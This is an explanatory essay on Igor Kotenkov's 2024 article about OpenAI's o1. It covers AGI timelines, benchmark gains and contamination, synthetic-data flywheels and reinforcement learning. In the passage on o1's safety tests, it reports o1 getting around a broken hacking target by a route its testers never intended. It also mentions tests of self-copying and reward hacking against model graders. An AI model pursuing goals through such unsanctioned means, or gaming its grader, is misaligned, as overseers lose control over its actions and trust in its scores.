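# Igor Kotenkov on AGI timelines and the pace of AI progress

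## Who Igor Kotenkov is and what is on record about AGI dates

Igor Kotenkov is a machine learning specialist who writes in Russian about artificial intelligence, on the Telegram channel Сиолошная (Sioloshnaya) and in long explanatory articles on Habr, a Russian technology site. Most of this writing is for curious readers outside the field. In spring 2023, Kotenkov and Pavel Komarovsky wrote explainers on the chatbot ChatGPT and on GPT-4, then the newest model from the American company OpenAI. Kotenkov also explains AI to businesses in Global CIO's *Artificial intelligence opportunities for practitioners and specialists*, which covers how neural networks learn, whether to trust them and how a company might use them.

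The article that bears most on the pace of AI progress is about o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. An English machine translation is online as prog.world's *Why OpenAI's New GPT Isn't Hype*. The translation has no byline or date, but it ends with an invitation to "my TG channel Sioloshnaya", which is Kotenkov's. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, the date on its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), and Kotenkov guesses that the full version might follow the US presidential election on 5 November. He therefore wrote the article between those dates, most likely in September.

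### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can do. An AGI timeline is an estimate of when it will arrive, given as a year, a range or a probability. Definitions of AGI differ. Some people would accept a system that matched humans at most office work, while others would also require the ability to make major scientific discoveries. Two forecasters could therefore agree on everything the technology will do over the next decade and still name different years for AGI.

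Most current arguments about timelines are about large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network that first learns to predict what comes next in a text and is then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The first stage, called pretraining, is the largest. The training program feeds the network a stretch of mostly human-written text, compares its prediction of the next word or piece of a word with the one that actually follows, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this over a vast body of text.

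Scaling means improving a model by using more computation, more data or a larger network. If bigger training runs keep producing better models, part of future progress depends on money and chips, which forecasters can project more easily than new ideas.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark, GPQA, consists of difficult questions in physics, biology and chemistry, and OpenAI reported that o1 answered them more accurately than human experts with doctorates. Because the result covers only one kind of question, it doesn't show how much of a working scientist's job o1 could do, and AGI forecasts depend heavily on that.

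### What Kotenkov has said about dates

In the pages found so far, Kotenkov doesn't name a year or a probability for AGI. The dates in the o1 article are for two product releases. Kotenkov guessed when the full version of o1 would come out and expected GPT-5 by the second quarter of 2025 "according to rumors".

That last phrase matters because anyone who covers AI news will pass on many predictions without necessarily believing them. Kotenkov labels the GPT-5 date as hearsay. The loose guess about o1, that it might be released after the election or after more safety checks, is Kotenkov's own.

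Kotenkov's comments in the article are about the speed of AI progress. He remarks that LLMs soon beat tests meant to be hard for them, and he expects models to help train their successors. These comments don't imply a short AGI timeline, because an arrival date also depends on how much progress is still needed. Someone can think that models are improving very fast and also think that a great deal of human intellectual work remains out of their reach, or have no view on how much remains.

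In the piece, Kotenkov imagines researchers running that process of models training models at full speed. The machine translation gives the result as "the end for humans let's finally start living!" The two halves make little sense together, but they look like an old internet joke in which the writer crosses out one thought, leaves it legible and adds a more cheerful one. A translation program could easily have dropped the strikethrough. If so, Kotenkov is playing with the idea that very capable AI could go badly or well. He gives no date, and counting the line as a prediction of either outcome would be a mistake.

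No comment by Kotenkov has turned up on the AGI forecasts of Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, or on two widely read scenarios with short timelines. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness", as quoted by Axios in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), calls it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, is a story in which AI far more capable than people, with aims its makers did not intend, exists by the end of 2027. Kotenkov may well have discussed any of these on the channel. Without the posts, there is no basis for placing Kotenkov among the believers or the sceptics, and we cannot tell from a single article from autumn 2024 whether Kotenkov's expectations have changed since 2022.

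### What LLMs could not yet do

Kotenkov does make one judgement in the article about how far the technology had come, after describing OpenAI's safety tests of o1. The tests ranged from whether o1 would swear on request to whether it could copy itself and keep running without human support. In one hacking exercise, the intended target was down because of a fault, and o1 obtained the answer by a route the testers had neither planned nor forbidden.

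Kotenkov calls this slightly creepy and connects it with instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals tend to make the same intermediate steps useful. More access and more resources help with almost any task, so a system may seek them even if nobody asked it to and it doesn't want power for its own sake. On this reading, o1 was still pursuing the goal its testers had set, and the problem was that they had said too little about which means were acceptable.

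Kotenkov then writes, in the prog.world translation, that LLM systems "are not yet so sophisticated that they can plot against people", break something on purpose and then lie about it. But Kotenkov adds that people do not fully control how the models behave, and that LLMs themselves generate and check some of the data that models learn from. Kotenkov advises readers to be careful what they wish for, and jokes about asking an AI to remove the people from the background.

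The two claims are compatible, because a model with no scheme of its own can still do something its developers would have prohibited had they thought of it. The hacking exercise is a fair example of this, but it is weaker evidence for the first claim. One episode in which a model pursued an assigned goal by unexpected means cannot establish that models were incapable of deceiving people on purpose, so the "not yet" has to rest on Kotenkov's general sense of what LLMs could do in 2024. More reassuringly, Kotenkov also reports that writing out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps before a final answer, made o1 better at resisting provocation and keeping to OpenAI's rules. Reasoning at length therefore seems to have helped with obedience in ordinary conversation, while the hacking exercise showed how a capable model could find a way around an obstacle when no rule covered it.

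The remark bears on timelines because it puts a rough upper bound on how capable Kotenkov thought the models of the day were. People can plan a deception and carry it out, and a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities presumably could too, even if it never did. If LLMs could not, they fell short of AGI in at least that respect. This is an inference, since Kotenkov is discussing safety in the passage and does not mention AGI. The word "yet" suggests he thought the limit might not last, but it doesn't indicate whether he had two years or twenty in mind.

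## How Kotenkov reads benchmark gains

In the o1 article, Kotenkov calls the progress "significant" and describes a pattern in tests of LLMs. Researchers devise a task they consider complex, show that current models fail it, and conclude that the models cannot plan or think. Three to five months later a new generation comes out "and suddenly everything is solved" (prog.world translation). Kotenkov writes that this happens often and treats o1 as the latest case.

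The example comes from a paper mentioned in the opening remarks at ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and a leading conference on language technology. The paper contained many problems that models could not handle. Kotenkov shows one in a screenshot, without naming the paper, and reports that the full version of o1 almost always solves it.

This is thin evidence. o1 may have done worse on the paper's other problems, and readers could not check because OpenAI had released only the preview and a smaller version. Selection is also a problem, because people have more reason to retell cases where models solved a task within months than cases where they kept failing. "Three to five months" is best read as a rule of thumb from someone who follows the field closely.

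The reasoning is stronger than the example. If failing a puzzle is good evidence that models can't plan, solving it should be at least some evidence that they can. A sceptic could fairly reply that success deserves less weight than failure, since a model may solve a puzzle because it has seen many like it, whereas failure on an easy puzzle is hard to attribute to anything but a lack of ability. Even so, concluding that LLMs cannot do something because this year's models fail at it looks weak if the next generation keeps succeeding.

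### What o1 scored, and with how many attempts

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, which it had released four months before o1, on a range of tests that included AIME, Codeforces and GPQA Diamond. AIME is a 15-problem exam for the strongest high school mathematicians in the United States. Codeforces is a programming contest site that gives competitors an Elo rating, as in chess. GPQA Diamond is the hardest set of questions in the GPQA science benchmark.

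| Test | Attempts per problem | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 64, majority vote | 13.4% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 1,000, ranked by a learned scoring function | – | 93% |
| Codeforces | up to 10 submissions | 808 (11th percentile) | 1,673 (89th percentile) |
| GPQA Diamond | 1 | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64, majority vote | 56.1% | 78.0% |

The number of attempts matters because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds one time in ten therefore has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Repeated attempts help a great deal in a programming contest, because a judging program checks each submission and a correct one counts even after several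 failures.

An exam like AIME gives no feedback on intermediate answers, so the model has to settle on one. Under majority voting, it submits the answer that came up most often across its attempts. This can produce the right answer even if only 40% of attempts are correct, provided the wrong answers are scattered, but it does harm when one wrong answer comes up more often than the right one. That may be why 64 attempts added nine points to o1's AIME score and less than one to its GPQA score. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, while a GPQA question has four options, and a model that lacks the necessary knowledge may pick the same wrong option every time.

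OpenAI reported a more dramatic example from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. With 50 submissions allowed per problem, a version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points, around the middle of the human contestants. Choosing those submissions at random would have earned 156 points on average. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, the same model scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

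The fairest comparison on AIME gives each model a single attempt, which yields 9.3% for GPT-4o and 74.4% for o1. The 93% reported for o1 came from choosing among 1,000 answers. The single-attempt gain is still enormous, and extra attempts can't account for it, since GPT-4o reached only 13.4% with 64 of them. But o1 also did far more computation within each attempt, and OpenAI ran it at the highest setting.

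On GPQA, o1 improved on GPT-4o much more in physics (from 59.5% to 92.8%) than in biology (from 61.6% to 69.2%). Longer reasoning presumably helps more with questions whose answers can be derived than with those that depend on recall. Overall, o1 beat experts with doctorates, who scored just under 70%, according to a news article reposted by Human Progress. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 fits Kotenkov's window of three to five months, though "everything is solved" would overstate any of these results.

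### A longer check

Humanity's Last Exam is a better test of the pattern because it was designed so that models of the time would fail it. Phan and colleagues (January 2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, collected very hard questions from many academic disciplines and removed those that leading models could already answer. In the revised paper, o1 had the best score on the full set of questions, 8%. A smaller OpenAI model, o3-mini, scored 13.4%, but only on the questions without images. Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

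That is about 66 percentage points above o1's 8% on the full set, a gain of three points a month over 22 months. At that average rate, scores rise 9 to 15 points in three to five months. Taken literally, Kotenkov's pattern fails here, because at least four such periods have passed and the best model still misses a quarter of the exam. The comparison also somewhat overstates the pace, because a model that can search the web or run code will answer some questions it would otherwise miss. Without a 2025 score under the same conditions, we can't say how many of the 66 points came from the tools.

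Kotenkov might reply that the remark was about single tasks that researchers cite as proof that models can't do something, not about broad exams. That is a fair reading of the article. The exam then supports a looser claim, that a test designed to defeat the best models loses most of its difficulty within two years.

Other tests look similar. By mid-2026 the score on GPQA Diamond had reached 94%, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by the blogger thezvi, and Anthropic considered the test saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. The climb from o1's 77% had taken almost two years. On RiemannBench, which covers research topics in mathematics, thezvi lists 34% for Claude Opus 4.8, 43% for Claude Mythos Preview and 55% for Claude Mythos 5. These gains between models are large, but in neither case was the test solved suddenly.

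### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

All these comparisons assume that a test keeps measuring the same thing. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, shows how that assumption can fail. It consists of 500 tasks from 12 public Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code from before programmers fixed it, and has to write its own fix. A grading program then runs tests that the model has never seen, some to check that the problem is gone and others to check that nothing else has broken.

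OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and removed the defective ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test itself, cites an earlier estimate on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that 5–10% of the remaining tasks were faulty, and now labels the whole test "Flawed".

The true share of faulty tasks seems to be higher. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. That is 16% of the full test, not counting any faults in the tasks OpenAI did not audit. Often the hidden tests required details missing from the task description. In one task, the tests called a function named get_annotation,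 so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another, the tests checked fixes for three bugs, only one of which was in the description.

Faults of this kind lower scores, but OpenAI also found leaks, which raise them. The tasks and the human-written fixes are public, so they easily end up in training data. OpenAI used its GPT-5 model to test what three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. All three could reproduce specific details of some tasks or their fixes. Given only a task's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the description and the fix word for word. Memorized details also helped when models were working on the tasks as usual. One task required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled roughly which release of the software had introduced it.

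Together, the two problems make high scores hard to interpret. If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. But LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified* leaderboard lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%. A model with that score on all 500 tasks must have passed around 50 of the 82. We can't tell from the score whether it remembered the fixes or was good at guessing what the original programmers would have done, which is a useful skill in its own right.

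Testers' choices also affect scores. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the tools, software environment and limits it gives the models and re-ran the main ones, and their scores rose significantly. Epoch AI also cuts off network access and deletes the later history of each project so that a model can't look up the answer, but the model could still use answers it learned in training.

### Familiarity or ability

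The main objection to Kotenkov's reading is that a model may do well on a benchmark because it was trained on the test, or on tests like it. The score is then a poor guide to what the model could do with unfamiliar work. OpenAI's audit is good evidence that this happened on SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the company believed that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of the test was in a model's training data, and it stopped reporting the scores.

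A benchmark can also mislead without any leak. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organisation METR recruited four programmers who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed AI-written fixes that the grading program had passed, and would not have accepted many of them into their projects. The sample is small, but it covers 95 of the 500 tasks, and the reviewers applied the standard a working programmer has to meet. The tasks are also modest. In METR's sample, the human fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average.

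The usual reply is that models soon score highly on newly written tests too. The best evidence for this here is the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems were new that spring. GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% as soon as the testing project MathArena added them in late March, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. Leaked solutions are unlikely to explain much of that score. Claude Mythos 5 later scored 99.8%, but this is weaker evidence because solutions had been circulating for longer by then.

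New problems are not enough to make a test trustworthy, though. FrontierMath, a set of original research-level problems by more than 60 mathematicians, appeared in November 2024, and OpenAI announced a record of about 25% with o3 the next month. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts that OpenAI's role in helping to pay for the benchmark emerged only after that announcement. In April 2025, o3 scored about 10% in an independent test. OpenAI said it had tuned the model for speed, according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. These developments are reasons to doubt that the original 25% was a plain measure of mathematical ability.

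Much of the disagreement is about what counts as "familiar". The olympiad result makes it unlikely that GPT-5.4 was reciting answers, but olympiad problems follow an established style, and models have decades of past papers to learn from. Someone who thinks LLMs are good at familiar kinds of problem and poor at new ones can therefore accept the result without changing their mind. They would want to see models tested on a kind of task they had not trained on.

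ARC-AGI was an attempt at such a test. It consists of small visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a new rule from a few examples. In *OpenAI o1 results*, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported only modest scores for o1 and asked why it had done better on exams. This was the best evidence against Kotenkov's reading when he wrote. Three months later, in December 2024, ARC Prize reported a far higher score for o3, which weakened that evidence. Three months is almost exactly the interval in the o1 article, but o3 had trained on the public example puzzles, so even this case does not settle how much of the gain came from familiarity. We found no later comment by Kotenkov on benchmarks, so we don't know what he made of the o3 result.

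## Why Kotenkov expected progress to continue after o1

Near the end of the o1 article, Kotenkov writes that OpenAI might not have enough data to train GPT-5. A new number in an OpenAI model's name usually means a larger network and a longer training run, which lead to better scores. But a larger model also needs more data, and for one the size of GPT-5, OpenAI would have to "scrape the bottom of the barrel", in the prog.world translation.

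The worry is easy to understand given how much text training takes. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its DeepSeek-V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That is very roughly a hundred million books. A larger network needs more text because it has more internal numbers to set, and it learns less each time it goes over the same text. The amount people write doesn't increase to match as models get larger.

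Kotenkov expected o1 or its successor to write a significant part of the missing data. Researchers call data written by a model synthetic data. A model that reasons well produces good worked solutions, and the next model learns from them and produces better ones for the model after that. Kotenkov compared this loop to a flywheel.

Kotenkov hedges by calling o1 "just an early experiment" and saying that some stages of its training probably worked only every other time. This is partly a reason for optimism, since an immature method has easy improvements left. He also says GPT-5 might improve by more or less than earlier generations had. He gives no rate of progress with either hedge, so his argument explains why progress could continue but not how fast.

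### How OpenAI trained o1

Pretraining uses existing text. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own output, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to work through a chain of thought before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 learned through this training to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one was failing.

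OpenAI also found that o1's accuracy on AIME rose steadily with more reinforcement learning, and also rose when o1 had more time to think about each problem. OpenAI's charts of both trends plot computation on a logarithmic scale, so equal gains in accuracy required multiplying the computation. If ten times the computation adds 15 points, the next 15 points take a hundred times the original amount.

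The finding still mattered for the data problem, because neither kind of scaling requires much new human text. OpenAI wrote that the limits on this approach differ considerably from those on pretraining. While developing o3, the next model in the series, OpenAI saw the same "more compute = better performance" trend in reinforcement learning.

### One turn of the flywheel

Suppose a model is asked for the smallest positive whole number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, 3 when divided by 5, and 2 when divided by 7. The answer is 23. The model writes 16 solutions, and four of them end in 23. A program compares each final number with the known answer and discards the twelve solutions that don't match. The remaining four become training data for the next model. People have to supply only the problem and its answer, not a written solution.

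The gain on this problem is small because the model could already solve it a quarter of the time. Gains on harder problems matter more. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 15% chance of producing at least one correct solution in 16 attempts. If training on easier problems raises the 1% to 10%, that chance rises to 81%. The trained model can therefore produce correct solutions to many problems for which the original model produced none.

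The pseudonymous writer gwern made much the same argument in a January 2025 comment quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025). Gwern wrote that much of the point of o1 was to generate training data for o3. When o1 reached the right answer after a long search, OpenAI could remove the dead ends and train the next model on what remained.

Reinforcement learning can also use the attempts directly. For its first reasoning model, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question and compared each answer's score with the average of the group:

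advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 answers are correct, those four get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other twelve get about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the correct ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing from that question. The model therefore needs harder problems as it improves.

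### Where answers are hard to check

An essay has no final number to compare with a correct answer. A developer can have another model grade it, but the model in training may learn to score higher without writing better essays, a failure known as reward hacking. For this reason, DeepSeek avoided such graders for reasoning tasks. It used them for general tasks such as writing, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round of reinforcement learning, because using them for more steps risked reward hacking.

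Checking also has to be quick. Tests can show whether a repair to a large program works, but they take a long time to run, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering. Its R1 reasoning model therefore improved less on software engineering than on competitive programming, compared with DeepSeek-V3, which shares the same pretraining. R1 had a Codeforces rating of 2,029, against 1,134 for V3. On the real software projects in SWE-bench Verified, R1 scored 49.2% and V3 42.0%.

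Much intellectual work is more like the essay than the remainder problem, so the flywheel argument is more convincing for mathematics than for AGI. But some of the gains spread. DeepSeek's researchers were surprised to find that long chains of thought also improved results on questions in the humanities and social sciences.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the open models

Kotenkov expected competitors to catch up with o1, followed by open models, which anyone can download. In January 2025, four months after the o1 preview, DeepSeek released R1, an open model that roughly matched o1. With one attempt per problem, R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME and o1 79.2%. On the 2025 exam, which was new when DeepSeek tested the models, R1 scored 75% and o1 80%.

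*DeepSeek-R1* also describes a working flywheel in detail. DeepSeek began with a base model, which has been pretrained but not trained further. Reinforcement learning alone raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote solutions that were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek filtered and rewrote several thousand of them, with human help, and used them to begin training a more readable model.

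After more reinforcement learning, that model attempted a large set of problems several times each. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct solutions, checking some by fixed rules and others by having V3 compare them with a reference answer. It added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing and translation. The version trained on this collection scored 78.1% on AIME, up from 74.0% for the version that had written the solutions, a gain of less than one problem on a 15-problem exam.

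The same collection improved smaller models much more. Training a small model on a stronger model's output is called distillation. A 32-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family scored 72.6% on AIME after distillation from R1. A base model of the same size scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. A distilled model with only 1.5 billion parameters reached 28.9%, three times GPT-4o's score.

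This is good evidence that model-written solutions are useful training data. But distillation transfers ability from a stronger model to a weaker one, while the flywheel requires a model to help produce a successor better than itself. The only step in R1's development that resembles this gave a small gain in mathematics. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

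R1 may also have benefited from text written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3 contained many of their answers. To test whether reinforcement learning worked without that help, DeepSeek ran a similar experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME, against 7.9% for the version tuned to follow instructions, so the method didn't depend on copying o1.

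### What became of Orion and GPT-5

Kotenkov passed on a rumour that GPT-5, code-named Orion, would arrive by the second quarter of 2025. In February 2025 Sam Altman announced that Orion would instead be GPT-4.5, OpenAI's last model without a chain of thought, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI released it that month. It was the company's biggest model to date, according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, more than five weeks after the second quarter ended.

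Kotenkov's expectation of a bigger model did not hold for GPT-5 either. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, whereas each earlier generation had used around a hundred times more than the last. The reason was the kind of training that o1 had introduced. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could now get the same result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on later training.

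This supports Kotenkov's broader view that o1 had opened another route to better models, but it also suggests that some of the progress after o1 was a one-time gain. When later training took only about 1% of the computation, a company could triple it while adding little to the total. Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that such growth could not last much more than another year, because later training would soon take up much of the budget. It also named shortages of good pretraining data and of tasks for reinforcement learning as possible limits.

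Kotenkov was right about the direction of synthetic data. At the GPT-5 launch, according to a transcript on Coconote, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the company had used o3 to write a "synthetic curriculum" that taught GPT-5 complex topics better than raw web text could. He expected each generation of models to produce more of this kind of data for the next. Forward Future's summary of an interview with Mark Chen, also of OpenAI, describes a similar shift toward model-written data as human-written material dwindles, especially for programming.

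The loop Kotenkov described exists at OpenAI, but the company did not say how much of GPT-5's training data came from o3, or how GPT-5 would have performed without that data. Writing a curriculum also differs from keeping solutions that a checker has approved, and Bubeck did not explain how OpenAI made sure the material was correct.

GPT-5 was better than o3, but by less than many had hoped. At the launch, OpenAI reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 69.1% for o3. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that when GPT-5 reasoned before answering, it gave about 80% fewer responses with factual errors than o3. Krietzberg (2025), in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, called it more of an upgrade than a great leap forward, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, judged it good but not great. Kotenkov's hedge was broad enough to cover almost any result, including this one.

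### Training on unfiltered output

Models can get worse when they train on unfiltered text from other models. Suppose a fact appears in one of every thousand documents, and a model reproduces that frequency exactly. If it writes a thousand documents for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case the successor never learns it and cannot pass it on. Over several generations, rare material disappears, and later models learn the mistakes of earlier ones.

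*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found this kind of decline in a series of models trained on their predecessors' output. The paper came out before Kotenkov's article, which does not discuss the problem.

The flywheel in the worked example avoids the worst of it because the checker removes wrong answers, and developers can keep the original human text in the training data so that rare facts stay available. DeepSeek also removed solutions that mixed languages or were hard to read. But a checker that tests only for correctness doesn't preserve variety. Four correct solutions may all use the same method, and a model trained on them may stop trying others.

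### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found evidence of that narrowing. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and counted a problem as solved if any of a model's attempts succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

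A made-up example shows how both results can be true. A base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A on 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

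Lucky guesses could have explained the base models' success, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the correct answers. The base model had written at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hardest school mathematics questions it solved. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, made good reasoning more frequent but did not create new kinds of reasoning. Distillation, by contrast, gave models new ways of reasoning.

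If that conclusion holds generally, repeated rounds of the flywheel would make the model more reliable on problems it can already sometimes solve and then stop helping, because the checker can only keep solutions the model is able to produce. Further progress would need better pretraining, which again runs into the shortage of data.

Greater reliability can still make a model much more useful. If only one of its 256 solutions is correct, a person without an answer key can't pick it out. Many hard problems also consist of manageable steps. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete ten in a row about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step, it will succeed about 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning on solvable sub-tasks can build complex reasoning that the base model did not have.

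*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested when this happens by controlling which skills a model had before reinforcement learning. When the model had the basic skills but had not learned to combine them, the trained version stayed ahead even at 512 attempts. When it had already memorized the combined task, the untrained version caught up by 32 attempts. Even where a gap remained at 512 attempts, the untrained model might still find the solution with more attempts, but too rarely to matter much in practice.

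There is also evidence from inside the networks. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features linked to reasoning that were negligible early in reinforcement learning and significant by the end. The paper presents this as direct evidence of new abilities. I would give it less weight than the controlled experiment, because these features may already have been available to the base model on the rare attempts that succeeded.

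As of 2026, the best-supported position is that reinforcement learning can combine skills from pretraining in new ways. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes that it is still unclear whether reinforcement learning can also teach completely new skills. DeepSeek's results fit this position. Its early experiments on a general model with 7 billion parameters brought no meaningful gain on AIME, while Qwen2-Math-7B, a model of about the same size built for mathematics, improved a good deal. Kotenkov's flywheel seems to need a capable base model to start, and how far it can then go is still unknown.

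### AI doing AI research

AI can also speed up its own development by doing research. While a model in the data flywheel writes material that its successor learns from, a model doing research helps decide how to build the successor by proposing experiments, writing code and interpreting results. A company could do either without the other. For example, a model might write millions of solutions for a training method that people designed, or it might invent a better training method that uses only human text.

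The evidence on research is recent.

Models can help with research and write training data at the same time, so a faster overall pace of progress wouldn't by itself support Kotenkov's 2024 claim. The speed-up might come from the research help rather than the data. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the earlier model's solutions and one without, and repeat the comparison over several generations.
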